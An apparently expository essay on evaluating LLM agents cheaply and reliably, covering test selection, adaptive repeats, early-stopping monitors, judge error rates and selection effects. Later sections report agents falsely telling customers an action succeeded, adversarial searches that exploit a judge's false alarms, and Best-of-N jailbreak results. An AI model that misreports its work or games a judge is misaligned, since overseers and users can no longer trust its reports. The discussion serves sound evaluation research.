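When a run costs $2, predicting which runs will fail can save a lot of money. A tester can use the predictions to choose tests, decide which of them to repeat, or stop a run once its outcome seems clear. Each use saves something different and biases the results differently.

| Use | What it saves | How it can bias the results |
|---|---|---|
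| Choosing tests before any run | whole tests | the chosen tests may be harder or easier than the rest |
| Dividing repeat runs among tests | repeats of tests that always pass | tests that fail early get most of the runs, and a lucky pass may end the testing of others |
| Stopping a run early | the remaining steps of the run | a predicted outcome replaces the real one |

### Choosing tests before any run

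*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tests on ten public benchmarks of 45 to 607 tasks each, including software repair, web browsing and customer service. Each benchmark had published results for 12 to 101 agents, so the researchers could check a selection without running the agents. They measured how closely the success rate on the selected tasks matched the rate on the whole benchmark, and how many failures the selection contained.

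Category Partition, an older software testing method that they adapted, sorts tasks by features such as type, source and length, then takes one task from each category in turn. Their difficulty judge is a language model that rates each task from 1 to 4 on five aspects, such as how much reasoning it requires. The judge reads the task but not any agent's results, and the agent attempts the hardest tasks first. The table gives the median error in the success rate, in percentage points, and the median number of failures when an agent attempts 20% of the tasks.

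| Benchmark and number of tasks run | Random choice | Category Partition | Difficulty judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair: 100 | 3.3 points, 27.4 failures | 1.8 points, 29 failures | 25.8 points, 53 failures |
| USACO, programming contests: 62 | 4.2 points, 37.2 failures | 13.8 points, 46 failures | 29.3 points, 53 failures |
| Online-Mind2Web, web browsing: 48 | 4.8 points, 30.3 failures | 1.7 points, 31 failures | 26.5 points, 44 failures |
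| TAU-bench, airline bookings: 10 | 10.8 points, 5.9 failures | 13.0 points, 8 failures | 14.0 points, 8 failures |

The difficulty judge is the best of the three at finding failures and the worst at estimating success rates, because a selection that contains more failures than random testing would find overstates the failure rate by the same margin. The typical agent fails 27.2% of all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 53% of those the judge selects, an error of 25.8 points. A tester who wants to find failures and also estimate success rates could sample tasks at random, with a higher known probability for hard ones, and correct the result with importance weights.

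Category Partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. Asgari and colleagues conclude that it estimates success rates significantly better than random choice, but their comparison favours it because Category Partition produces one fixed selection per benchmark, while the figure for random choice is the average error of 100 selections. If errors are roughly Gaussian, a single random selection has a lower error than that average about 57% of the time. Category Partition had a lower error than the average on seven of the ten benchmarks. One random selection per benchmark would do at least as well about a third of the time, assuming that a selection that beats the average for one agent on a benchmark beats it for all of them. The significance test also counts every agent separately, although agents on the same benchmark share the same selection.

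The difficulty judge's advantage also shrinks when we count failures per dollar instead of per test, because hard tasks take longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge's 100 tasks cost $80 and the random ones $45, so the judge's tasks yield 0.66 failures per dollar, compared with 0.61 for random choice. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, they yield fewer than random choice, 0.43 compared with 0.51. These figures exclude the cost of the judge's ratings, which was about $8 for SWE-bench Verified, but a tester can reuse the ratings for every later agent.

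The judge might have remembered the benchmarks from its training data. To check, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends before most of the benchmarks appeared, and found a similar pattern. However, the typical agent fails between 27% and 77% of the tasks on these benchmarks. Difficulty ratings may not help much in predicting the failures of a booking agent that handles nearly every request correctly but occasionally issues a forbidden refund on an easy one.

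### Dividing repeat runs

Because an agent's results vary, a tester usually runs each test several times, but equal repetition wastes runs on tests that never fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, use *Thompson sampling*, a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, to decide what to run next. It works as follows:

1. For each scenario, keep a probability distribution over its unknown failure probability. At the start, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
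2. Draw one random value from each scenario's distribution.
3. Multiply each value by the scenario's impact, a fixed number that represents how much a failure would matter.
4. Run the scenario with the largest product.
5. Update that scenario's distribution with the result and return to step 2.

After f failures and s passes, the distribution of a scenario's failure probability is Beta(1 + f, 1 + s), which has a mean of (1 + f)/(2 + f + s). Suppose scenarios A and B have the same impact. A has failed one of its two runs, so its mean is 0.5, and B has passed all four of its runs, so its mean is 0.17. A random draw from B's distribution still exceeds one from A's about 11% of the time, so the method keeps testing B occasionally. If B passes again, that figure falls to about 8%.

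The impact is 5 if the scenario requires an irreversible action, 4 if it requires a change that involves payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change and 1 if the agent only has to look something up. These scores describe the task rather than the agent's mistake. When an agent should refuse a refund, the correct sequence of actions may contain no change, so issuing the forbidden refund could have an impact of only 1. Doing nothing when the agent should cancel a booking has an impact of 5. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that their rule cannot infer the severity of a new failure from the run.

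A second version also uses features of the scenarios, such as whether several flights are involved. After every run, it fits a model that predicts each scenario's failure probability from these features, and it weights this prediction as two extra runs. This helps with scenarios that have not yet run.

The researchers tested the methods on 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent in 70 airline scenarios, so each "run" in the experiment reveals a recorded result. The score is the total impact of the failures found, which the table shows as a percentage of the highest score possible with every result known in advance.

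| Method | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally often | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Random | 24% | 37% | 82% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 67% | 70% | 100% |
| Highest observed failure rate × impact | 82% | 83% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86% | 90% | 100% |

The third and fourth methods choose a random scenario 10% of the time. With 50 runs, Thompson sampling with features scores 3.5 times as high as equal repetition. It finds about twice as many failures, roughly 44 compared with 22, and their average impact is 1.7 times as high. A tester could also have raised the average impact by choosing scenarios with an impact of 5. The features make no detectable difference from 150 runs onwards. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also report five times as much impact per dollar, but their costs cover only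 the simulated customer, not the agent.

The score counts every failure, including repeats from the same scenario. Each scenario has up to 17 recorded runs, so 44 failures could come from as few as three scenarios. An engineer looking for faults to fix would learn more from the first failure in each of 44 scenarios. Repeats are useful for measuring how often a scenario fails, but the method biases that measurement too. Suppose a scenario fails half the time, and the tester drops it if the first run passes but runs it nine more times if the first run fails. The observed failure rate is then 0% in half of all experiments and 55% on average in the other half, so the overall average is about 28% instead of 50%. A tester can avoid this bias by using the adaptive runs to find failures and a separate set of runs, with the same number for each scenario, to measure rates.

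### Stopping a run early

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, try to shorten each run by predicting its outcome. At every step, their program computes several hundred features of the run so far, including counts of edits, tests and errors, a numerical summary of the text, and, where the benchmark provides a correct solution, how closely the agent's work matches it. One classifier then estimates the probability of success and another the probability of failure. If either estimate crosses a threshold, the program stops the agent and records the predicted outcome.

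The classifiers learn from other agents' runs on the same benchmark. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, and Toolathlon tests the use of many tools.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, model not in training data | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
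| TerminalBench, surrounding software not in training data | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

Lowering the threshold saves more steps but makes the measured success rates less accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.75 saves 63% of the steps but changes success rates by an average of 4.1 points. At a threshold of 0.95, the program stops about 35% of runs and predicts 95% of those correctly. About 1.2% of all runs are failures that it records as successes, and about 0.5% are successes that it records as failures. These errors partly cancel, so measured success rates rise by about 0.8 points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents hardly changes.

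A shift of one percentage point matters little for an agent that fails 30% of its tasks, but it is 100 times the failure rate of an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs. A tester who stops a promising run early also misses any failure that would have happened later, such as a forbidden refund in the last message. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development and full runs for final scores.

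Stopping a failing run saves less of it when the failure becomes apparent late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models read completed, failed runs and rate each turn's relevance to the failure. Across five sets of conversations and agent tasks, only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating. The first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run, so a monitor that stopped the run there would save 16% to 41% of it. The raters knew how each run ended, so the same turns may be harder to recognise while the run is in progress.

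Baidya and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate how much each turn contributes to the outcome, using data labeled only with each run's final result. On customer support conversations, its best accuracy was 81%, compared with 70% for a monitor trained to predict the final result from every partial conversation. The gain was only 2 points on each of the two agent benchmarks. A setting lets the user trade accuracy for earlier alerts without retraining. Each decision costs less than a thousandth as much as asking GPT-5.2 whether the run will fail.

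### Hard tasks, weak models and bad runs

A monitor may predict failures well without detecting anything wrong in the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each, solving the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

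Researchers usually grade such predictors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The predictor in the example scores 0.90 over all 20 runs but only 0.5 among attempts at the same task, because it assigns them all the same risk.

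A monitor's overall AUROC on a large benchmark comes almost entirely from comparing runs of different tasks or by different models. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, at most 0.07% of the compared pairs were runs of the same task by the same model. Even if a monitor improved from guessing to perfection on those pairs, its overall AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. A high overall AUROC is therefore almost no evidence that a monitor can tell a good run from a bad one when both are of the same task by the same model.

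The table gives their results for 80,000 runs of a software agent using three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor uses | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Past failure rate for that task and model, nothing from the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The signal grows as the run continues, but fewer than half of the runs last 20 turns. On 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC for the same task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 at every point up to turn 20, although the overall score was about 0.67. Published monitors and classifiers that read the model's internal activations also had little success early in a run.

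Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, separate the model's effect on failure from the task's. They used single attempts by seven models at the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The share of 16 other models that failed an issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the first 20 steps of the run scored at most 0.63. When they compared different models on the same issue, these predictors scored about 0.61, and a predictor given only the model's identity scored 0.72.

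The predictors did not receive the model's name, but they seem to have distinguished strong models from weak ones by their behaviour. When the weaker of two models failed an issue and the stronger solved it, the predictors ranked the two runs correctly 68% to 69% of the time. When the reverse happened, they were right only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding a predictor's score did not measurably improve predictions based on the issue's difficulty and the model's identity. Shi and Assunção tested mainly simple text classifiers and a small fine-tuned language model, so a better predictor might still find useful information in the runs.

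In repeated runs by two Llama models, the difficulty of the issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes and chance differences between runs for 42%. A monitor that recognised bad runs could trigger a second attempt that would often succeed, whereas one that recognised hard issues would trigger it where another failure is most likely.

Better training labels may help. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labels only the steps from that point on as failing, instead of every step in the failed run. On two web benchmarks with five models, monitors trained this way scored between 0.65 and 0.85. But these scores also combine different tasks, and later steps are more likely to be labelled as failing, so the scores do not show how well a monitor distinguishes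 two runs of the same task at the same step.

### Where the critique matters

The critique matters least for choosing tests and dividing repeats. Both depend on how often each test fails, so the tester needs a predictor that recognises hard tasks. In replayed experiments with a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved more tasks by dividing attempts according to estimated success rates and costs than by only stopping unpromising runs. Stopping became worthwhile only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

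That threshold applies to someone who wants the agent to solve as many tasks as possible. A benchmark evaluator only needs to predict the outcome correctly, and EarlyEval can often do this from the task and the kind of agent. When Shi and colleagues removed all the features that describe the agent's behaviour, the program still stopped 23% of runs with 95% accuracy. The remaining features include the text of the agent's actions, so the program may still have used information from the run. But the training data appears to include other agents' attempts at the same tasks, which would let the program learn which tasks are easy.

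A prediction based only on the task reflects how other agents performed on it and adds no evidence about the new agent. If a developer changes a prompt and the agent begins to fail an easy task, such a predictor may stop the run early and record a success. A tester can guard against this by finishing a random sample of the runs the predictor would stop, and by comparing the predictor's AUROC on repeated runs of one task with its overall AUROC.

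The critique matters most for guiding a search during a run. Multilevel splitting, for example, copies the runs that have come closest to failure. If all the runs start from the same task, a score that depends only on the task is the same for every run, so the method would copy runs at random. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.54 would do only slightly better than chance. Current monitors therefore do not provide the graded score that language model agents lack.

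### Learning from weaker models

The continuation approach assumed that weak agents reveal where a strong one will fail. Much of this holds on software benchmarks. Shi and Assunção used other models' results to predict a model's outcomes with an AUROC of 0.92, which shows that models largely fail on the same issues. They found few stable exceptions, as a particular model's strengths on particular issues explained only 4.6% of the variation in outcomes in the repeated runs.

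The baseline that Asgari and colleagues built from other agents' results selects the tasks that about half of those agents solve, because these best separate good agents from bad ones. It usually estimated success rates badly and often found fewer failures than random choice. Uesato and colleagues' method would instead favour the tasks that other agents fail most often, so these results do not test it.

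Signs of failure within a run transfer less well to new agents. On TerminalBench, 83% of EarlyEval's predictions of success were correct at its chosen threshold when the training data excluded the agent's model, compared with 69% when the data excluded the software that manages the model's tools and steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that these signs are clearer in weaker agents, so a monitor tested only on weak agents may perform worse on a strong one.

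All these results concern common failures, and many of those failures reflect a lack of ability. In Shi and Assunção's main data, 45% of failures were on issues that none of the seven models could solve. But an agent may need more ability to issue a forbidden refund, just as the earlier agent had to learn to start its car before it could crash. Before relying on weaker models, a tester would need to check that they commit the same kind of failure.

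### Estimating and forecasting rare outputs

None of these predictors measures how often a rare failure occurs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates the probability that a language model's reply to one fixed prompt will have a chosen property. The only randomness comes from the model's token sampling. The estimator uses importance sampling, and its proposal distribution is a second language model whose replies have the property more often.

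The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and compared its estimates with independently obtained reference values. For one group of events, about whether particular tokens appear, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct Monte Carlo when the probability was below one in 10 million. That figure accounts for preparing the second model.

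When each estimate used 128 replies from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The estimate for an event with a probability of one in 100 million might therefore fall anywhere between about one in 1.6 billion and one in 6 million. These estimates are imprecise, but a direct Monte Carlo sample of 128 replies would almost certainly not include the event at all.

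The two models tested, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, are far smaller than the models used in current agents. The method also needs the probability of every token, which companies often do not provide. A booking agent's run may contain thousands of tokens over many turns, so its importance weights could be very uneven.

Operators of a service with many users also have to consider prompts that their testers never tried. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Jones and colleagues study how the risk of a rare behaviour grows with the number of queries, and extrapolate from measured probabilities to larger deployments. Extrapolation is necessary because a few unusual prompts can account for most of the risk, and a small sample may contain none of them.

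A simple forecast of this kind would extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in samples of different sizes. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with probability one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability one in 100,000. If every further tenfold increase in prompts also raised the highest probability tenfold, the riskiest of a million prompts would produce the behaviour 1% of the time. The forecast will be too high if the growth slows, and too low if real users send a kind of prompt missing from the sample. It also requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities for individual prompts, which an estimator like the one above could supply if it worked on larger models.

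## Judge errors and selection effects in adaptive testing

A simulator calculates the position of every vehicle at every step, so it can detect collisions exactly. A misleading closeness score may slow the search, but it cannot make the simulator record a crash that did not happen. For a language model agent, the tester often depends on a *judge*, the program, person or model that decides whether a run was a failure. A judge can miss real failures and flag good runs. Adaptive testing adds another error, because a tester who selects the worst of many results selects results that are bad partly by chance.

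### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose 0.1% of the booking agent's runs fail, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of good runs. In 100,000 runs, we would expect these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged runs, or about 8%, are real failures. If the judge caught every failure, that share would rise only to 9%. If it flagged 0.1% of good runs instead of 1%, the share would rise to 47%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise concludes that when violations are rare, most of the error comes from false alarms rather than missed cases.

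*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, gives the general rule. If a fraction p of cases are positive, a flag is right at least half the time only if the tool is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one. The required ratio is 99 when p is 1% and 999 when p is 0.1%. The judge in the example has a ratio of 90, which is below both.

The flags also overstate the failure rate elevenfold, at 1.089% instead of 0.1%. The standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, is

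failure rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Here the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting such a corrected score with a confidence interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the acceptance limit instead. If an agent may fail in at most 0.1% of runs, the limit on flagged runs becomes 1.089%, barely above the 1% that the judge would flag for an agent that never fails.

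Both versions need a very precise estimate of the false alarm rate. If the tester puts it at 0.9%, the corrected failure rate doubles to 0.21%, and at 1.1% the corrected rate becomes negative. Measuring the false alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points (one standard error) would take about a million good runs with reliable labels, and a tester who had those would have little need for the judge. Reading the 1,089 flagged runs and counting the real failures takes much less work. This removes the false alarms but does not find the 10 missed failures among the nearly 99,000 unflagged runs.

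A program can sometimes do part of the judging. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, counts the violations that a program can verify and adds a judge's estimate for the rest. Because the judge flags too many violations, the benchmark also reports a corrected figure, but only as a check on the main result.

No correction works if the judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's food-ordering agent. Its automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 conversations in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125, but the pass/fail result depended only on crashes and fixed rules, so every conversation passed. Human reviewers also miss defects. Of two people who independently read 80 conversations,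 one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged the same 8.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Even if the agent never fails, a search of 300 runs has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm from the judge in the example. If an adversary raises the agent's failure rate to 10% and the judge's error rates stay the same, 91% of flagged runs are real failures. But an adversary that maximises the judge's score gains as much from a good run that the judge wrongly flags as from a real failure, so guidance can also lower that share.

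Suppose the judge flags half of all good runs in which the customer mentions an earlier refund. Few ordinary customers mention one, so the overall false alarm rate is still 1%. Now suppose the adversary learns to mention a refund in every test, and this does not make the agent fail more often. The judge then flags half the runs, and only about one flag in 550 is a real failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how often this happens with attacks that try to make language models give harmful replies. People read 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78%, apparently because it swapped the two shares.) One attack, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 replies to variations of a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the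 lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than chance. They rated only replies that the first judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge recognises, so they would probably do better on ordinary output. But a search returns flagged replies, so the low accuracy is the relevant figure for its results.

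The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request before calling an attack successful. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, five of them have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful reply. But the judge may make the same mistake on every reply to a request, in which case the extra replies add little evidence.

### Agents that wrongly report success

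A booking agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it has not. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and measured it in 9,876 customer service runs by eight model families. A program had judged each run by comparing its final state with the correct one, so the verdicts did not depend on what the agent wrote. Advani then searched the last message of each failed run for phrases that claim success or admit failure. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the resulting labels in a sample of 200.

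| Domain | Runs | Failures | Failures with a false claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) ended in a false claim. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, the share was 76%, but this covers only two of the four agent designs and only failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict.

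Taking the agents' claims at face value would count the 616 runs as successes and put the success rate at 89% instead of 82%. Checking the final state removes this error. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also verify the state, which may explain why false claims were so rare there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain.

Language model judges that read the runs were poor at telling false successes from real ones. Across five models with five prompts each, the best AUROC was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

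The study's AppWorld comparison is weaker than it looks. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, but the task was to rank false successes against failures that the agent had admitted. A perfect judge would call both incomplete and score about 0.5.

Advani also reports that a simple classifier based on word counts caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, while the best judge caught 13%. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's test. At the judge's rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would have caught only 22% of the false successes. The classifier's AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence that it outperforms the judges.

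A final-state check can also miss violations of procedure, since an agent can skip the identity check and still leave the database in the correct state. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found such violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a related benchmark counted as successes. Their method relies partly on a language model judge, so those figures may include false alarms.

### The worst of many scenarios

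Even a perfect judge leaves the problem of luck. Suppose a tester runs 200 scenarios ten times each, and the agent fails 10% of the time in every one. The probability that a given scenario shows four or more failures is 1.28%. The probability that at least one of the 200 does is

1 − (1 − 0.0128)²⁰⁰ = 92%.

The tester will probably find two or three such scenarios and may report that the agent fails 40% of the time in them, although none is worse than the rest. An adaptive search adds to the problem by trying more scenarios and returning to those where early runs failed.

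Developers face the same effect when they try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the gap between that score and performance on new data the *winner's curse*. They repeatedly split a separate set of test items in two, weight the prompts by their scores on one part, measure them on the other, and average the results.

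The simplest remedy is to rerun the selected scenarios and discard the original results. Suppose the tester reruns the five worst scenarios 50 times each and confirms only those that fail at least 12 times. A scenario with a true failure rate of 10% will fail about five times and has a 0.3% chance of reaching 12, so the chance of a false confirmation among the five is under 2%. A scenario with a true failure rate of 40% will be confirmed 99% of the time. At the $2 per run assumed earlier, the 250 reruns cost $500, compared with $4,000 for the original 2,000 runs.

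### Selection-aware stress testing

Reruns can confirm that one scenario is bad, but a developer may want to make a claim about a whole kind of task. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, consider a team that picks the best of several workflows, meaning ways of organising an agent's steps, and then looks for tasks on which the winner loses its lead. If both choices use the same results, luck can affect both. Their method, SASST, works as follows:

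1. Write down all the claims to test, then split the tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half, keeping repeated runs of a task together.
2. On the discovery half, find the rule for weighting tasks that most weakens the workflow's lead. The rule may use only features known before a run, such as the length of the goal or the tools required.
3. Reject rules that depend on too few tasks, and resample the discovery tasks to see whether the search keeps finding a similar rule.
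4. Freeze the rule and recompute the comparison on the confirmation half.
5. Confirm a claim only if the rule is stable and an error margin wide enough to cover all the planned claims supports it.

Suppose a workflow leads by 10 points on 30 short tasks and trails by 10 points on 10 long ones, so its average lead is 5 points. Giving each long task three times the weight of a short one reduces the lead to zero. It also reduces the effective sample size from 40 tasks to 30, and more extreme weights would reduce it further.

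The proof of validity applies to large samples. It assumes that the confirmation tasks are independent draws from one distribution and that no task carries too much weight. It covers only mixtures of tasks already in the benchmark. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the stratified sampling used in the agent experiments.

In simulations with at least 1,000 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.75% to 95.3% of the time. With 40 confirmation tasks, the standard margins covered all ten claims together in only 90.6% to 93.5% of trials. A more cautious formula, which divides the permitted error equally among the claims, raised this to between 96.4% and 97.6%. With 200 confirmation tasks, SASST found and confirmed a planted weakness in 64.6% of trials. That test reused earlier random seeds, so it is not an independent validation.

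The agent experiments ran 80 customer service tasks twice with each of three workflows, for 480 runs per model. With Qwen3-8B, a workflow that adds planning and a verifier led the basic one by 3.75 percentage points on the discovery tasks, or three successes in 80 runs. The two tied on the confirmation tasks. A different workflow did best with a second small model, and SASST confirmed none of the ten claims for either model.

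These results do not show that the workflows are equally good. The standard error of the Qwen3-8B comparison on the confirmation tasks was 7.9 points, so the experiment could not have confirmed a true lead of 3.75 points. All three workflows scored zero in 104 of the 160 combinations of task and seed, so those combinations provide no evidence about which workflow is better.

### What each remedy costs

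Holding back data to check findings reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured both effects for a method that looks for properties of test questions associated with errors. With 41 candidate properties and no real pattern in the data, the search selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time, and a check on held-out questions cut this to 8.5%. But with samples of 115 to 160 questions, the method confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time.

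SASST has the same weakness. With 200 confirmation tasks and an effective sample size of 100, its cautious formula detected a ten-point disadvantage in only 40% of simulations. A discovery half of the same size would bring the total to 400 tasks. Running three workflows twice on each task would then take 2,400 runs, or $4,800 at the assumed price. Repeating the same tasks more often would not replace adding new ones, because the method treats each task as one observation.

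Reruns are therefore the better choice for a tester with a list of suspicious scenarios. They take fewer resources and require no assumptions about how the tasks were drawn, only that the new runs are independent and that the agent has not changed. SASST is worth the extra resources when a decision depends on how a workflow performs across a type of task and the team has hundreds of tasks. If new tasks are easy to write, the team could instead describe the type of task where it suspects a weakness, write new examples and compare the workflows on those, so that every new run tests the suspected weakness.

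Neither reruns nor confirmation tasks correct the judge. If mentioning an earlier refund makes the judge flag good runs, it will flag them in all 50 reruns and on every confirmation task, and the false failure will look well established. Before rerunning anything, the tester should read a few of the flagged runs or compare the database with the correct result.
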